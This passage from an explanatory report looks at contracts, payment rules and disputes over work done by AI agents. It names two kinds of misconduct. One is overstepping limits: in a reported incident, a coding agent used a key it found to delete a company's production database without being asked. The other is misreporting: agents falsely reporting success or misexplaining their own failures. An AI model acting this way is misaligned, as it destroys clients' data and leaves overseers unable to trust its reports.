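The buyer must also revoke acceptance within a reasonable time and before the goods change substantially for reasons other than their own defects. A store changes as staff add products and customers place orders, so the provider could soon argue that the shop is trying to return something different. Revoking would also be of little practical use to a shop that had deleted its old store.

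### The German duty to accept

Section 640 of the German Civil Code, reproduced in Forum Verlag's *Die gesetzliche Regelung*, requires a client to accept work that conforms to the contract and does not allow refusal because of insignificant defects. The section applies to contracts for work, which include contracts for custom software, according to the law firm Caspers Mock (2023). A defect is insignificant if, after weighing both sides' interests, it is reasonable to expect the client to stop delaying completion of the contract.

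Whether a defect is significant depends on more than the cost of repairing it. Blankenstein, a German lawyer, gives the example of an apartment building with no railing on one flight of stairs. A railing would cost a few hundred euros, but the client may refuse the building because somebody could fall. Other factors include how much the defect affects how the whole work functions and whether it is only cosmetic. Many insignificant defects can add up to a significant one. In version A, a German shop would probably have to accept the store, though it could argue that 60 small gaps together are significant. In version B, it could refuse because a store that can't take cards fails at its main function.

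A shop that has to accept the work can still protect itself by naming the missing photographs when it accepts. According to VDE Verlag, a technical publisher, the client then doesn't have to prove the defects it named, but acceptance otherwise takes effect and the warranty period starts. A client that knows of a defect and accepts the work without reserving its rights loses several of them, including the right to demand a repair.

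Silence can also count as acceptance. Once the work is finished, the contractor can set a reasonable period for acceptance. The work then counts as accepted unless the client refuses it within that period and names at least one defect. Forum Verlag's *Abnahme als Fälligkeitsvoraussetzung* notes that this version of the rule has applied since January 2018. If the client is a consumer, the contractor must also explain the effect of silence in writing. Unlike the UCC, this rule requires a specific request and a deadline.

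A German client can also accept by using the work or paying for it without reservation. According to the law firm Silcher (2019), use counts only if the client has had a reasonable period to examine the work, and moving into a building is not acceptance if the client has already refused the building over significant defects. Payment is riskier because Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that it can amount to acceptance even if the client could not examine the work beforehand. A shop whose software pays invoices automatically could therefore accept the new store before anyone has opened it.

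### Paying for a customer's silence

Some companies that sell customer-service agents charge for each "resolution", and they often infer one when the customer stops replying. Satisfied customers often leave without saying so, so a provider that charged only for confirmed answers would go unpaid for much good work. But counting silence as a resolution also means charging for some customers who gave up.

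Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer confirms that an answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A conversation that a frustrated customer leaves after an answer can therefore count as resolved. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but not if the customer phones the shop instead. It doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question, or if Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

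Intercom lets businesses set Fin to collect information before connecting a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person but stops replying without providing that information, Intercom still charges for a resolution.

In July 2026, Salesforce began charging $2 per resolution for its Agentforce Help Agent, and announced that there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* quotes a more precise rule from Prasad Raje, the executive responsible for the product. A conversation with enough messages counts as resolved if the customer gives no feedback, doesn't ask for a person and stays silent for two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call. Salesforce can therefore still charge for a conversation when an unhappy customer leaves without saying so. Raje was asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor,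 and replied that Salesforce cannot see why a customer leaves.

Zendesk also has an AI model read the conversation after 72 hours of silence and decide whether the agent satisfied the request. If the model decides it did, Zendesk charges for a "verified resolution". Otherwise the conversation counts as a "contained resolution", which is free.

| Provider | Silence that counts | What happens if a customer gives up after a wrong answer |
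|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Leaving after an answer without asking for more help | The client pays |
| Salesforce | Two hours in a chat, ten minutes on a call | The client pays, unless the customer gave negative feedback |
| Zendesk | 72 hours, followed by an AI check | The client pays only if the AI model judges the request resolved |

Zendesk's rule is the best of the three for the client, but the AI model has access only to the text. If the agent confidently gives the wrong return address and the customer doesn't reply, the conversation may look successful. Zendesk has also tightened its rules. Its 2024 definition counted some automatic replies to emails as resolutions if nobody responded for 72 hours. Zendesk stopped charging for those in May 2026.

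That change also altered the reported success rate. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the automated resolution rate now includes verified and contained resolutions. If an agent handles 1,000 conversations, with 500 verified resolutions and 150 contained ones, its reported rate rises from 50 to 65 percent, but the client still pays for only 500. A client comparing providers by resolution rate needs to know which definition each one uses.

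Suppose the shop uses Fin for its 1,000 weekly customer messages and gets a resolution rate of 67 percent, the average reported in Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). It pays about $663 a week. If 100 of the 670 customers counted as resolved had given up, the shop would waste $99. It would probably lose more from believing it had helped those customers. It could estimate how many had given up by contacting a random sample of those who stopped replying.

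In law, this is a condition of payment rather than ordinary acceptance. Section 2-606 concerns the silence of a buyer who has had a chance to inspect the goods, but the silent party here is the shop's customer, who never agreed to the pricing and doesn't know that leaving triggers a charge. If a client disputes a bill, Salesforce offers transcripts, which show whether it applied its rule correctly but not whether the customer got help.

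### Automatic release of payment

Some freelance platforms treat a client's silence as acceptance, which protects freelancers from clients who take the work and stop responding. Upwork's escrow terms for fixed-price jobs have long given the client 14 days to approve the work or ask for changes after a freelancer submits it and requests payment. If the client does neither, Upwork releases the money. Fiverr has traditionally marked an order complete after three days without a response.

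The review period runs whether or not the client opens the file. Three days may be enough to check a logo, but not 50 reports that a provider's agent submits at once. A fairer period would depend on how much work there is to check, or would start only when the client has everything it needs to check it. Under ERC-8183, the payment standard mentioned earlier, a job that expires without a decision leads to a refund rather than payment.

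### Approving more than people can read

A client may approve every delivery without inspecting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal, in June 2025, of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

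The company produced three times as many changes, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68 percent of changes, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Throughout, they approved about half of all changes without comment. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

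A developer who finds that a change has broken something can reverse it with another change. The share of changes that were reversals fell slightly, which He and colleagues reasonably take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the new code had regularly stopped the product from working, reversals should have jumped.

Reversals reveal much less about hidden defects, because somebody has to notice a defect before reversing it. If *d* is the share of changes that are defective, *c* the share of those defects that somebody catches, and *u* the share of caught defects that developers undo rather than repair, then

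reversal rate = *d* × *c* × *u*.

A steady rate can conceal a rise in *d* if *c* falls. In this invented example, developers reverse every defective change they catch:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective | 40 (4%) | 120 (6%) |
| Caught and reversed | 20 | 40 |
| Reversal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Still hidden | 20 | 80 |

Hidden defects have quadrupled, but the reversal rate is the same. The study doesn't show that this happened at the company, but *c* could well have fallen as people read less of the code. The AI reviewers may have made up for that, but the reversal rate can't show whether they did.

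Growth also makes the reversal rate look lower than it is. Suppose developers reverse 2 percent of changes, three months after making them. A company that makes 1,000 changes in January and 1,300 in April will record 20 reversals in April, or about 1.5 percent of that month's changes. Some defects also take longer to appear than the study lasted, and developers may never reverse code that is merely hard to maintain.

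Developers often repair a fault instead of undoing the change, so He and colleagues also looked at repairs. They estimated that, by April 2026, AI use had raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times what they would otherwise have been, and all changes to 1.8 times. They could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. After completing an AI-written change, developers were more likely to submit a fix within a week, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by nearly the same amount, which suggests that they were just busier. This comparison would miss a fix made by another developer.

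A company could estimate its hidden defects by examining a random sample of approved changes in depth. It could also plant known faults in proposed changes, as OverclaimBench did in its files, and measure how many its reviewers catch.

When a company approves a code change made in-house, the approval only resembles a client's acceptance of work. If an outside provider had written the code, approving it unread could count as actual acceptance, and the client would have a harder time arguing later that it could not have found the fault. A client that plans to read only a sample should therefore state in the contract that approving a delivery doesn't mean it has inspected every part.

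### Terms to settle in advance

The contract should say how long the client has to inspect the work, what its silence means and how long it can raise hidden defects. The shop's clause might read:

> The shop has five business days after handover to test the store. Opening the store to customers during that time does not count as acceptance. If the shop has not responded by the end of the fifth day, the provider will send a reminder to a named employee, and the store counts as accepted two business days later. The shop may accept the store with a list of defects, which the provider must still correct. After acceptance, the shop may claim only for listed defects and for any others that reasonable testing would not have found and that it reports within 90 days.

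Five business days leave time for the correction procedure described earlier, which gives the provider until Wednesday to finish its repairs. The reminder is based on the German rule. Sending it to a named employee makes it less likely that two pieces of software will complete the acceptance without a person involved.

In version A, the provider hands over the store on Friday. If the shop runs its script on Monday, it can send back the list of 60 products. If some photographs are still missing the next Friday, it can accept the store with those products listed. If the shop ignores both the store and the reminder, the store counts as accepted on the following Tuesday. The shop then loses its claim for the missing photographs, because a simple test would have found them.

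Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 60 photographs load from the old store's server and vanish when that store closes a month later. The shop can still demand a repair if testing the new store with the old one switched off was not a reasonable precaution. The parties could avoid arguing over which tests were reasonable by listing the required ones in the contract and treating any defect those tests would miss as hidden.

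A 90-day limit may not be enforceable everywhere. Under the German Civil Code, in an extract printed by VDE Verlag, a provider's standard terms must generally allow at least one year for reporting defects that are not obvious. That rule protects consumers directly, and German courts often apply similar limits to standard terms between businesses. A shop that negotiates its own clause has more freedom, but it might still ask for a year if the fault it fears most would appear only at tax time.

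## What is owed for partial or defective work

Once the time for corrections has run out, the shop and the provider have to agree on a dollar amount. There are several legal ways to calculate it, and they can give quite different amounts for the same shop.

A third version of the job, version C, helps to compare them. The agent stops after moving 1,200 of the 2,000 listings, and the provider never finishes. Another provider would charge $3,000 to move the remaining 800. This is more than the $2,400 of the original price that covered those listings, because a new provider has to learn how the first agent set up the store.

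Some of the methods also need market values. Suppose other providers would charge $8,000 for the whole migration, so the shop's $6,000 price is a good deal. At market prices, the work delivered is worth $7,800 in version A, $7,000 in version B and $4,400 in version C. The shop hasn't paid anything yet.

### The cost of repair

Courts in the United States and England usually try to put the client in the position it would have been in had the work been fully performed. The simplest way is to subtract the cost of repairing or finishing the work from the price. The shop then owes $5,700 in version A, $5,100 in version B and $3,000 in version C, and in each case it gets a complete store for a total of $6,000. If finishing the job in version C cost $7,000, the shop would owe nothing and the provider would owe the shop $1,000.

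The shop can also claim other losses that it can prove and the provider could have foreseen, unless the contract excludes them. If the broken checkout in version B cost the shop $400 in profit before somebody fixed it, the shop would owe $4,700.

Repair cost is a poor measure when the repair would cost far more than it is worth. So Kent, whose builders installed the wrong brand of pipe, could claim only his house's loss in value, which was close to nothing. English courts can also refuse to award the cost of repair, according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press. In *Ruxley Electronics v Forsyth* (1995), a builder made a swimming pool nine inches shallower than the contract required. Rebuilding it would have cost £21,560, but the pool was safe for diving and worth as much as a deeper one. The House of Lords refused to award the rebuilding cost and left the owner with £2,500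 for his lost enjoyment.

Suppose the shop's contract required one image format and the agent used another that looks identical on every screen. If converting the photographs would cost $2,000, the shop would probably have to pay all or nearly all of the $6,000. But if an agent could convert them overnight for $5, the conversion wouldn't be wasteful, and the shop could insist on the format it asked for. As agents make repairs cheaper, providers will be able to use this exception less often.

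A court wouldn't call the repair wasteful in any of the three versions. In version A, the repair costs $300 and the missing photographs lower the value by $200, which is too small a gap. In versions B and C, the repair costs less than the lost value. The shop generally can't claim the full lost value in those versions, because it could avoid the difference by hiring somebody to do the repair.

### Goods kept and goods sent back

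A buyer of goods can also keep the good part of a delivery and reject the rest. Suppose the printer's 2,000 framed photographs cost $5 each, or $10,000 in total, and 60 arrive cracked. If the shop keeps 1,940 and returns the 60, it pays $9,700 under the UCC. If replacements cost $7 each, it can also claim the extra $2 on each of the 60, reducing the bill to $9,580.

The shop might prefer to keep all 2,000. Section 2-714, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Buyer's damages for breach in regard to accepted goods*, covers that case. Damages for a breach of warranty are usually the difference between what the accepted goods are worth and what they would have been worth as promised. If a cracked frame is worth $1, the shop's loss is $240 and it pays $9,760.

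Under section 2-717, the shop can deduct its damages from whatever it still owes under the same contract if it notifies the seller, rather than paying in full and then suing. It can't deduct them from the bill for a separate order of business cards, and if it deducts too much, it is in breach itself.

### Reducing the price in proportion

The UN sales convention gives buyers another option. Under article 50, reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 50 CISG*, a buyer that keeps defective goods can reduce the price by this formula:

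reduced price = contract price × (value of the goods delivered / value of conforming goods).

Both values are as of delivery. If the convention applied to the store, the shop would owe $5,850 in version A ($6,000 × 7,800/8,000), $5,250 in version B and $3,300 in version C.

Price reduction comes from Roman law. Liu (2005), in *Price Reduction for Non-Conformity*, explains that damages protect the benefit of the buyer's bargain, while price reduction preserves the ratio of price to market value. A buyer who agreed to pay 80 percent of the market price for sound goods pays 80 percent of the market value of the defective ones. Subtracting the repair cost is therefore the wrong calculation under article 50, although the two methods often give similar results.

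The shop agreed to pay 75 percent of the market price, so under price reduction it pays 75 percent of what the delivered work is worth. It would do better with damages, because each dollar of lost value reduces the price by only 75 cents. Price reduction is better for the buyer when the market has fallen, which could easily happen with agent work. Suppose that by Friday other providers would do the whole migration for $2,000, and the 1,200 listings in version C are worth $1,100. The lost value is now $900, so the shop would still owe $5,100 if it claimed damages. With a proportional reduction it would owe $3,300.

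A buyer can get a price reduction even when events outside the seller's control excuse the seller from paying damages, according to UNCITRAL's digest of decisions (2016). Price reduction covers missing quantity as well as poor quality, but not late delivery. The price can fall to zero if the goods are worthless, as in a German case about bottles that cracked or lost their sterility in transit because of poor packaging. The buyer must normally have given notice of the defect, and loses the right to a reduction if it refuses a proper offer to correct the goods. The buyer can't also claim damages for the same drop in value.

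In principle, the buyer reduces the price by declaring the reduction, but Liu notes that a seller that disagrees can go to court, where the buyer has to prove both values. Buyers mostly use article 50 as a defense when a seller sues for the price.

The convention covers goods, so it wouldn't govern the shop's migration. The Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, have the same formula and apply it to other kinds of contract. The shop and the provider could write the formula into their contract, but they would need to say who estimates the two values.

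### Work abandoned part-way

These calculations assume that the provider can claim some payment, but in version C it might not be able to, because it agreed to a lump sum for the whole job. Lawyers call such a contract "entire", meaning that one side has to finish before the other has to pay. According to the Law Reform Committee of South Australia's *Entire Contracts and the Rule in Cutter v Powell* (1986), courts have applied this rule regardless of how much work was done or how much the client benefited, subject to exceptions such as substantial performance.

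The case in that title concerned a sailor who joined a ship from Jamaica to Liverpool as second mate. The captain promised him 30 guineas, far more than the usual wages, if he served for the whole voyage. The sailor died after seven weeks, less than three weeks before the ship arrived. In 1795 an English court held that his widow could recover nothing.

In *Sumpter v Hedges* (1898), the Court of Appeal applied the rule to a builder who ran out of money before finishing. Sumpter had agreed to build two houses and stables for £565 and had done work worth £333 when he stopped, according to LawTeacher's *Sumpter v Hedges* (2021). Hedges, who had already paid him part of the price, finished the buildings with materials that Sumpter had left on the site. The court let Sumpter recover the value of those materials but nothing more for his work. Hedges could choose whether to use the loose materials,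 but he had no real choice about keeping half-built houses on his own land, so a court couldn't treat keeping them as a new promise to pay.

New Hampshire had reached the opposite result in *Britton v. Turner* (1834). Britton agreed to work for Turner for a year for $120 and left after nine and a half months. Quimbee's *Britton v. Turner*, a case brief, says that Turner offered no evidence that the departure had cost him anything. The jury awarded Britton $95, which is exactly his share of the year's wages:

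$120 × 9.5/12 = $95.

The state's highest court upheld the award. Under its rule, a worker who quits can recover the value of the benefit to the employer, minus the employer's damages. In 1848, Woods wrote in *Laton v. King* that the rule was "not open to doubt" in New Hampshire. The court also considered the whole deal, not just the last unpaid month. In *Hagerty v. Nashua Lock Co.* (1883), a dispute over an unfinished two-year contract, Doe took into account that the worker had received more than he earned in the first four months.

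Other states were slower to agree. Woodward's *The Law of Quasi Contracts* quotes an Iowa judge who approved of the decision but remarked that people often called it "good equity, but bad law". Modern American law is closer to *Britton*. Section 36 of the *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* gives a party in material breach a claim for the net benefit it has conferred. That benefit is measured by comparing the client's position with the one full performance would have produced, and the party in breach has to prove the amount. A court may refuse the claim if that party acted fraudulently, so a provider that knowingly reported 2,000 finished listings could lose even the payment for 1,200.

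In version C, the net benefit is $3,000, because the shop must spend another $3,000 to get the store it was promised for $6,000. Under *Sumpter*, the provider's claim would depend on whether the shop could choose whether to keep the work. If the 1,200 listings are in a separate new store, the shop can delete them and continue with the old one, so they are more like Sumpter's loose materials than his walls. If the agent was changing the shop's only live store and left it half converted, the shop has as little choice as Hedges did. It's hard to see why the provider should earn less in the second case for the same work.

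#### The English proposal

The Law Commission's 1983 report, which criticized the outcome in *Bolton*, also proposed a bill to change the rule. As the Law Reform Committee of South Australia describes the bill, someone who did part of the work could claim what it was worth to the client, up to a proportionate share of the price. The client's losses would be deducted from that sum, including losses that a clause in the contract prevented the client from claiming as damages. That inclusion is relevant where software companies limit their liability.

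In version C, the 1,200 listings are worth $4,400 to the shop, but the claim is capped at 60 percent of the price, which is $3,600. Finishing the job costs another $3,000, so the shop would spend $6,600 in total, $600 more than it agreed to. After deducting that $600, the shop owes $3,000.

The limit has more effect when finishing the job is cheap. If a newer agent could move the last 800 listings for $800, subtracting that cost from the price would give the provider $5,200 for three fifths of the job. The bill would give it $3,600, and the shop would keep the saving.

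One of the law commissioners, Brian Davenport, dissented. He thought a householder's best protection against a builder who leaves for another job is the power to refuse to pay until the builder comes back. Parliament never enacted the bill. South Australia's builders' association told the committee there that the rule did not much concern its members because their standard contracts kept it from applying, although it could still apply to smaller builders.

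#### Prices for separate parts

The parties can avoid most of this uncertainty with a divisible contract, which prices each part of the work separately. If the shop agreed to pay $3 per completed listing, the provider would earn $3,600 for 1,200 listings, and the shop could still claim its extra $600 for the rest.

A unit price may not be enough to make a contract divisible. In a 1928 South Australian case, a contractor putting up a fence for £37 a mile stopped after twelve miles over a dispute about its route, and the court still treated the contract as entire. A clause saying that the provider earns each payment separately is safer. The prices also have to cover everything that matters. At $3 per listing, the provider in version B would earn the full $6,000 before damages, because nobody put a price on the checkout.

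Here is what the shop would owe under each method, ignoring lost sales:

| Method | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price less cost of repair or completion | $5,700 | $5,100 | $3,000 |
| Price less loss in value | $5,800 | $5,000 | $2,400 |
| Proportional reduction, as in article 50 | $5,850 | $5,250 | $3,300 |
| Lump sum, as in *Sumpter* | $5,700 | Nothing, if the breach is material | Nothing |
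| Benefit less damages, as in *Britton* | $5,700 | $5,100 | $3,000 |
| $3 per completed listing, before damages | $5,820 | $6,000 | $3,600 |

The choice of method is worth up to $3,600 in version C, but it matters so little in version A that the parties would be foolish to argue about it.

### An escrow with two outcomes

Courts can choose any amount between nothing and the full price. A payment system designed for AI agents may be much less flexible. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out the Ethereum payment standard mentioned earlier, an escrow in which a program holds the client's money until an evaluator decides whether the job is done. The draft dates from February 2026. A job is always in one of six states:

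| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client has created the job, with an evaluator and an expiry time | The client pays in the agreed price, or rejects the job |
| Funded | The escrow holds the whole price | The provider submits work, the evaluator rejects the job, or the job expires |
| Submitted | The provider has recorded a reference to its work | The evaluator completes or rejects the job, or the job expires |
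| Completed | The provider has the price, less any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | The client has its money back | Nothing |
| Expired | The client has its money back | Nothing |

The evaluator can be a person, a program or the client itself. In version A, the provider would probably be owed $5,700 under contract law, but the evaluator can only pay it $6,000 or nothing. The evaluator can't send the job back for the 60 photographs, because rejection is permanent, and its decision can't be appealed.

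An evaluator can partly get around the ban on corrections. Because the program doesn't check the store, the evaluator can leave the job in the Submitted state while the provider adds the photographs, and then complete it. But the provider can't submit a second time, so the record still refers to the original delivery. The evaluator also has to act in time, since anyone can trigger a refund once the job expires.

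Because of that refund, the client gets the money if no one responds, whereas on Upwork the freelancer does. Crapis and colleagues argue that the provider is safe once it starts work because the client can't withdraw the money, but a client that is also the evaluator can reject good work or let the job expire, and keep both the work and the money. An independent evaluator may be biased toward approval. In the sample code, its optional fee comes out of the price of a completed job, so it earns nothing by rejecting the work.

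Crapis and colleagues kept the design small, reasoning that many jobs need only a locked payment, a delivery and one party to confirm it, and that a minimal core is easier to combine with other programs. Anything more elaborate can go into a "hook", an optional program that runs before and after most steps.

People who had built similar systems raised objections in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum. A developer of Alkahest, a competing escrow system that allows new attempts until a job expires, asked what happens to a provider whose work needed only a minor revision. The client can open a new job, but that takes extra work, and the new job might have a different evaluator. The developer suggested an optional path from Rejected back to Funded. Another participant wanted linked jobs for work that can be judged only some time after delivery. A team running its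 own system since December 2025 said the difficult part was building a reliable evaluator for subjective work, which the draft leaves to others. Others objected that the standard describes ordinary escrow and contains nothing specific to agents.

#### Milestones and add-ons

The shop could get something like a divisible contract by splitting the migration into several jobs: four batches of 500 listings at $1,000 each, the checkout at $1,500, and a final test of the whole store at $500. If the agent in version C never started on the checkout, the provider would collect $2,000 for two full batches and nothing for the 200 listings in the third.

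Milestones work less well when faults are scattered across the job. In version A, if each batch contains a few of the 60 listings without photographs, a strict evaluator would reject all four batches, and the provider would lose $4,000 over a $300 repair. Smaller batches don't help much, because with 20 batches of 100 and the faults spread at random, only about one batch would have no faults. Each batch therefore needs a tolerance, such as five missing photographs.

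A hook could provide partial payment because it can hold money of its own, although it can't change what the core escrow does. Suppose the shop puts $3,000 in the core escrow and $3,000 in a hook. In version A, the evaluator completes the job and enters a $300 deduction. The core pays the provider $3,000, and the hook pays it another $2,700 and returns $300 to the shop. In version B, the evaluator rejects the job and the shop gets everything back. This is roughly how substantial performance works. Another hook could block any rejection until the provider has had two days to make repairs, but it couldn't postpone the expiry date.

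Add-ons have risks of their own, since a faulty hook can freeze a job until it expires. For most simple jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend no hook, or only a simple one that enforces rules. All-or-nothing payment is a poor fit for a $6,000 store, but it is probably fine for a $20 job, where arguing about a deduction would cost more than the deduction.

### Money as a score

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, published in 2025, measures how much money each model would have earned on more than 1,400 freelance software tasks, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. The benchmark credits a model with either the full price of a task or nothing.

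Money earned, repair cost and pass rate can each favor a different agent. Suppose three agents do the same ten jobs: nine small ones at $200 each and one large one at $6,000. Agent X does all the small jobs perfectly, but its work on the large one is useless. Agent Y does the large job and four small ones perfectly, but its work on the other five is useless. Agent Z leaves a minor fault in every job. Each fault costs $20 to repair in a small job and $300 in the large one.

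| Agent | Pass rate | Earned, all-or-nothing | Cost to repair everything | Earned, price less repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | $1,800 | $6,000 | $1,800 |
| Y | 50% | $6,800 | $1,000 | $6,800 |
| Z | 0% | $0 | $480 | $7,320 |

X has the best pass rate, Y earns the most if payment is all-or-nothing, and Z's work is the cheapest to repair. A client that can't make repairs and mostly has small jobs should hire X. A client with a competent employee to fix small faults should hire Z, even though it looks worthless on the first two measures. The last column shows that a score in dollars also depends on the payment rule used to calculate it.

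A grader can turn repair cost into a percentage score by dividing it by the price and subtracting the result from 100 percent. Version A then scores 95 percent, version B 85 percent and version C 50 percent. This score has a practical meaning that a count of criteria lacks, but 85 percent is still generous for a store that can't take cards. Adding the client's losses during the repair to the repair cost would help. If the shop loses $400 a day and the repair takes two days, version B costs the shop $1,700 and scores 72 percent.

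The score should also include the cost of finding the faults. In version A, checking every listing by hand would take 11 hours, which at $30 an hour adds $330 to the $300 repair. An honest report that lists the 60 products avoids that cost.

Repair costs also fall as agents improve, so the same deliverable could score better next year. A benchmark that uses repair costs should take its prices from a single date. Some harm has no repair price. If the agent published customers' addresses, taking down the page might cost $10, but that figure barely reflects how bad the mistake was.

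## Disputes over defective delivery

Those calculations assume that the shop and the provider agree on what went wrong. Often they won't, and somebody will have to prove what happened. In version A, the provider might say that every photograph was in place on Friday and that the shop's staff must have deleted 60 of them. In version B, it might blame the company that processes the shop's card payments.

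### What each side has to prove

In an ordinary civil case, the side with the burden of proof must show that its account is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, that side loses.

A provider that sues for its $6,000 has to prove that a contract existed and that it did the work at least substantially as agreed. If the contract made a working checkout a condition of payment, the provider also has to prove that the checkout worked. A shop that claims compensation has to prove that the provider made a promise and broke it, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was. If the shop has accepted the work, it may also have to prove that the photographs were already missing at handover.

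If the provider promised only careful work, the shop has to prove carelessness, and most of the evidence is on the provider's computers. American courts let each side demand the other's documents before trial, but doing so would cost far more than a $900 repair. A client should therefore make sure the contract requires the provider to hand over the records with the work.

### The records of an agent's job

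The first record to keep is every version of the brief. Suppose a manager at the shop sent the provider a chat message on Wednesday saying not to bother with photographs of discontinued products, and the 60 products are among them. The message could defeat the shop's claim, unless the contract allows changes only in a signed document. Baker Donelson's *Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier* describes a similar risk when a software company adds AI terms to an older contract without specifying which document prevails. The law firm also warns of disputes when an AI tool changes after a client has started relying on it, so the records should identify the model and version that did the work.

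Logs show which files the agent opened, which commands it sent and what came back. The provider usually holds them, so the shop may suspect that somebody has edited them. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps reveal edits because even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. In *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, Kotecha (2025) proposes that every piece of evidence carry a hash, a reliable timestamp and the digital signature of whoever submits it.

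The shop can get much of this protection with an email. On Friday it exports a copy of the new store, calculates the copy's hash and sends the hash to the provider. If the two sides later disagree about when the photographs disappeared, the shop can show that its copy has not changed since Friday. A hash cannot show that a file is accurate, so a log that wrongly recorded 2,000 successful uploads would still match its hash.

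An agent's own explanation of a failure is weaker evidence than the logs. It may help an investigator find the right log entry, but an agent can give a plausible but wrong account of its mistake as easily as it can falsely report success.

Both sides should keep their records once a dispute seems likely. If the provider's system deletes logs after a month, someone has to turn off the deletion. In American courts, if a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to that party.

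### When several causes combine

Suppose the logs show what happened to all 60 missing photographs. The shop's export file contained wrong addresses for 35, the old store's hosting company failed to respond for 20, and the agent skipped 5 for no visible reason. The repair costs $300, or $5 per photograph. The shop pays $175 if it told the agent to use those addresses, and the provider pays $25 for the photographs the agent skipped. The provider also pays the remaining $100 if it promised to deliver all the photographs. If it promised only careful work, it pays that $100 only if a careful provider would have tried those downloads again.

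Responsibility is harder to divide when a single failure has several causes. In April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had told it to delete a database. It found an access key on the user's machine and used it to send the delete command.

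Abdelwahab works for Railway, which hosted the database, and his account includes the company's own mistakes. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower keys, but its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command deleted the database at once. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone. PocketOS founder Crane blamed both the agent and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). It also extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

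Courts usually start by asking whether the loss would have happened without the act in question. Here, the database would have survived if the agent had asked first, if the key had carried narrower permissions, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. Because all three causes meet this test, a court would have to look at what each company had promised to decide who should pay. A car rental business that lost bookings would probably have to claim against PocketOS, because its contract was with that company.

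Countries differ on whether a client's carelessness should reduce its compensation. In *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1995), a contractor cleaning asbestos roofs contaminated the bank's premises. Although the bank had been careless, England's Court of Appeal refused to reduce its damages because the contractor had broken a promise that did not depend on fault. American courts have traditionally taken a similar view of contract claims, though they deny compensation for losses the client could reasonably have avoided. German courts can divide the loss according to each side's contribution. If the shop's carelessness had helped break the checkout, a provider that had promised a working one might owe the whole $900 in England but only part of it in Germany.

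Unlike a builder, the agent's provider can repeat the migration on a copy of the store, using a corrected export file, and see if the photographs appear. An agent may behave differently each time, so one successful run proves little, and the provider should run the job perhaps 20 times with the original file and 20 times with the corrected one. The test also requires the original model, which may no longer be available by the time the case reaches a judge.

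### Dividing the risk in advance

Lawyers who draft these contracts try to settle such questions before the work starts. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, published in September 2026, says the market has no standard approach yet. Vendors of standard AI products commonly disclaim responsibility for the output, but clients increasingly resist this when a vendor uses AI to do contracted work. They ask for tests, measurable accuracy standards, human review at set points, and real remedies. Vendors reply that AI makes mistakes unpredictably, that the client's own data may be faulty, and that a modest fee does not justify unlimited liability.

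The firm recommends giving each risk to the party that controls it. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the specifications and acceptance criteria, using approved tools, and testing the work. The client would be responsible for the data and instructions it supplies, any changes it makes after delivery, and acting on the work without a review it had agreed to do. For example, the vendor would pay for a security flaw that was in AI-written code at delivery, but the client would bear the risk if it changed the code and didn't test it again. This is one firm's advice, so it shows what negotiators argue about but not how often each side wins.

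An exclusion for "customer-supplied inputs" needs careful wording. Everything in the new store comes from the shop's old data, so a provider could argue that almost any fault results from the shop's inputs. A narrower clause might read:

> The provider is not responsible for a failure to the extent that an error in the shop's export file caused it, unless one of the checks listed in this contract would have revealed the error.

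A duty to review the work can be just as dangerous for the client. If a shop's contract requires its staff to approve each of 1,000 weekly customer messages, and nobody has time to read them, the shop has taken on the risk of the agent's mistakes without gaining any protection.

#### Tests and accuracy standards

Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways from AI Implementation Dispute Resolution Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit* (2026) advises companies to run the old and new systems side by side for work such as payroll, test the new one at peak activity, and get an independent quality review before using it. Running both systems also produces evidence, so neither side has to rely on memory in a dispute. For example, if the shop keeps both stores working for a week, the records might show that the same order came to $40 in one and $44 in the other.

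An accuracy standard can protect the provider as well as the client. If the contract requires 99.5 percent of the 2,000 listings to be correct, the agent may get only 10 wrong, so version A, with its 60 missing photographs, is a breach. If the standard is 95 percent, the agent may get 100 wrong, and the shop has no claim for the photographs. The shop should set the percentage based on what errors would cost it, and should specify essential requirements such as card payments separately.

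#### Disclaimers and caps

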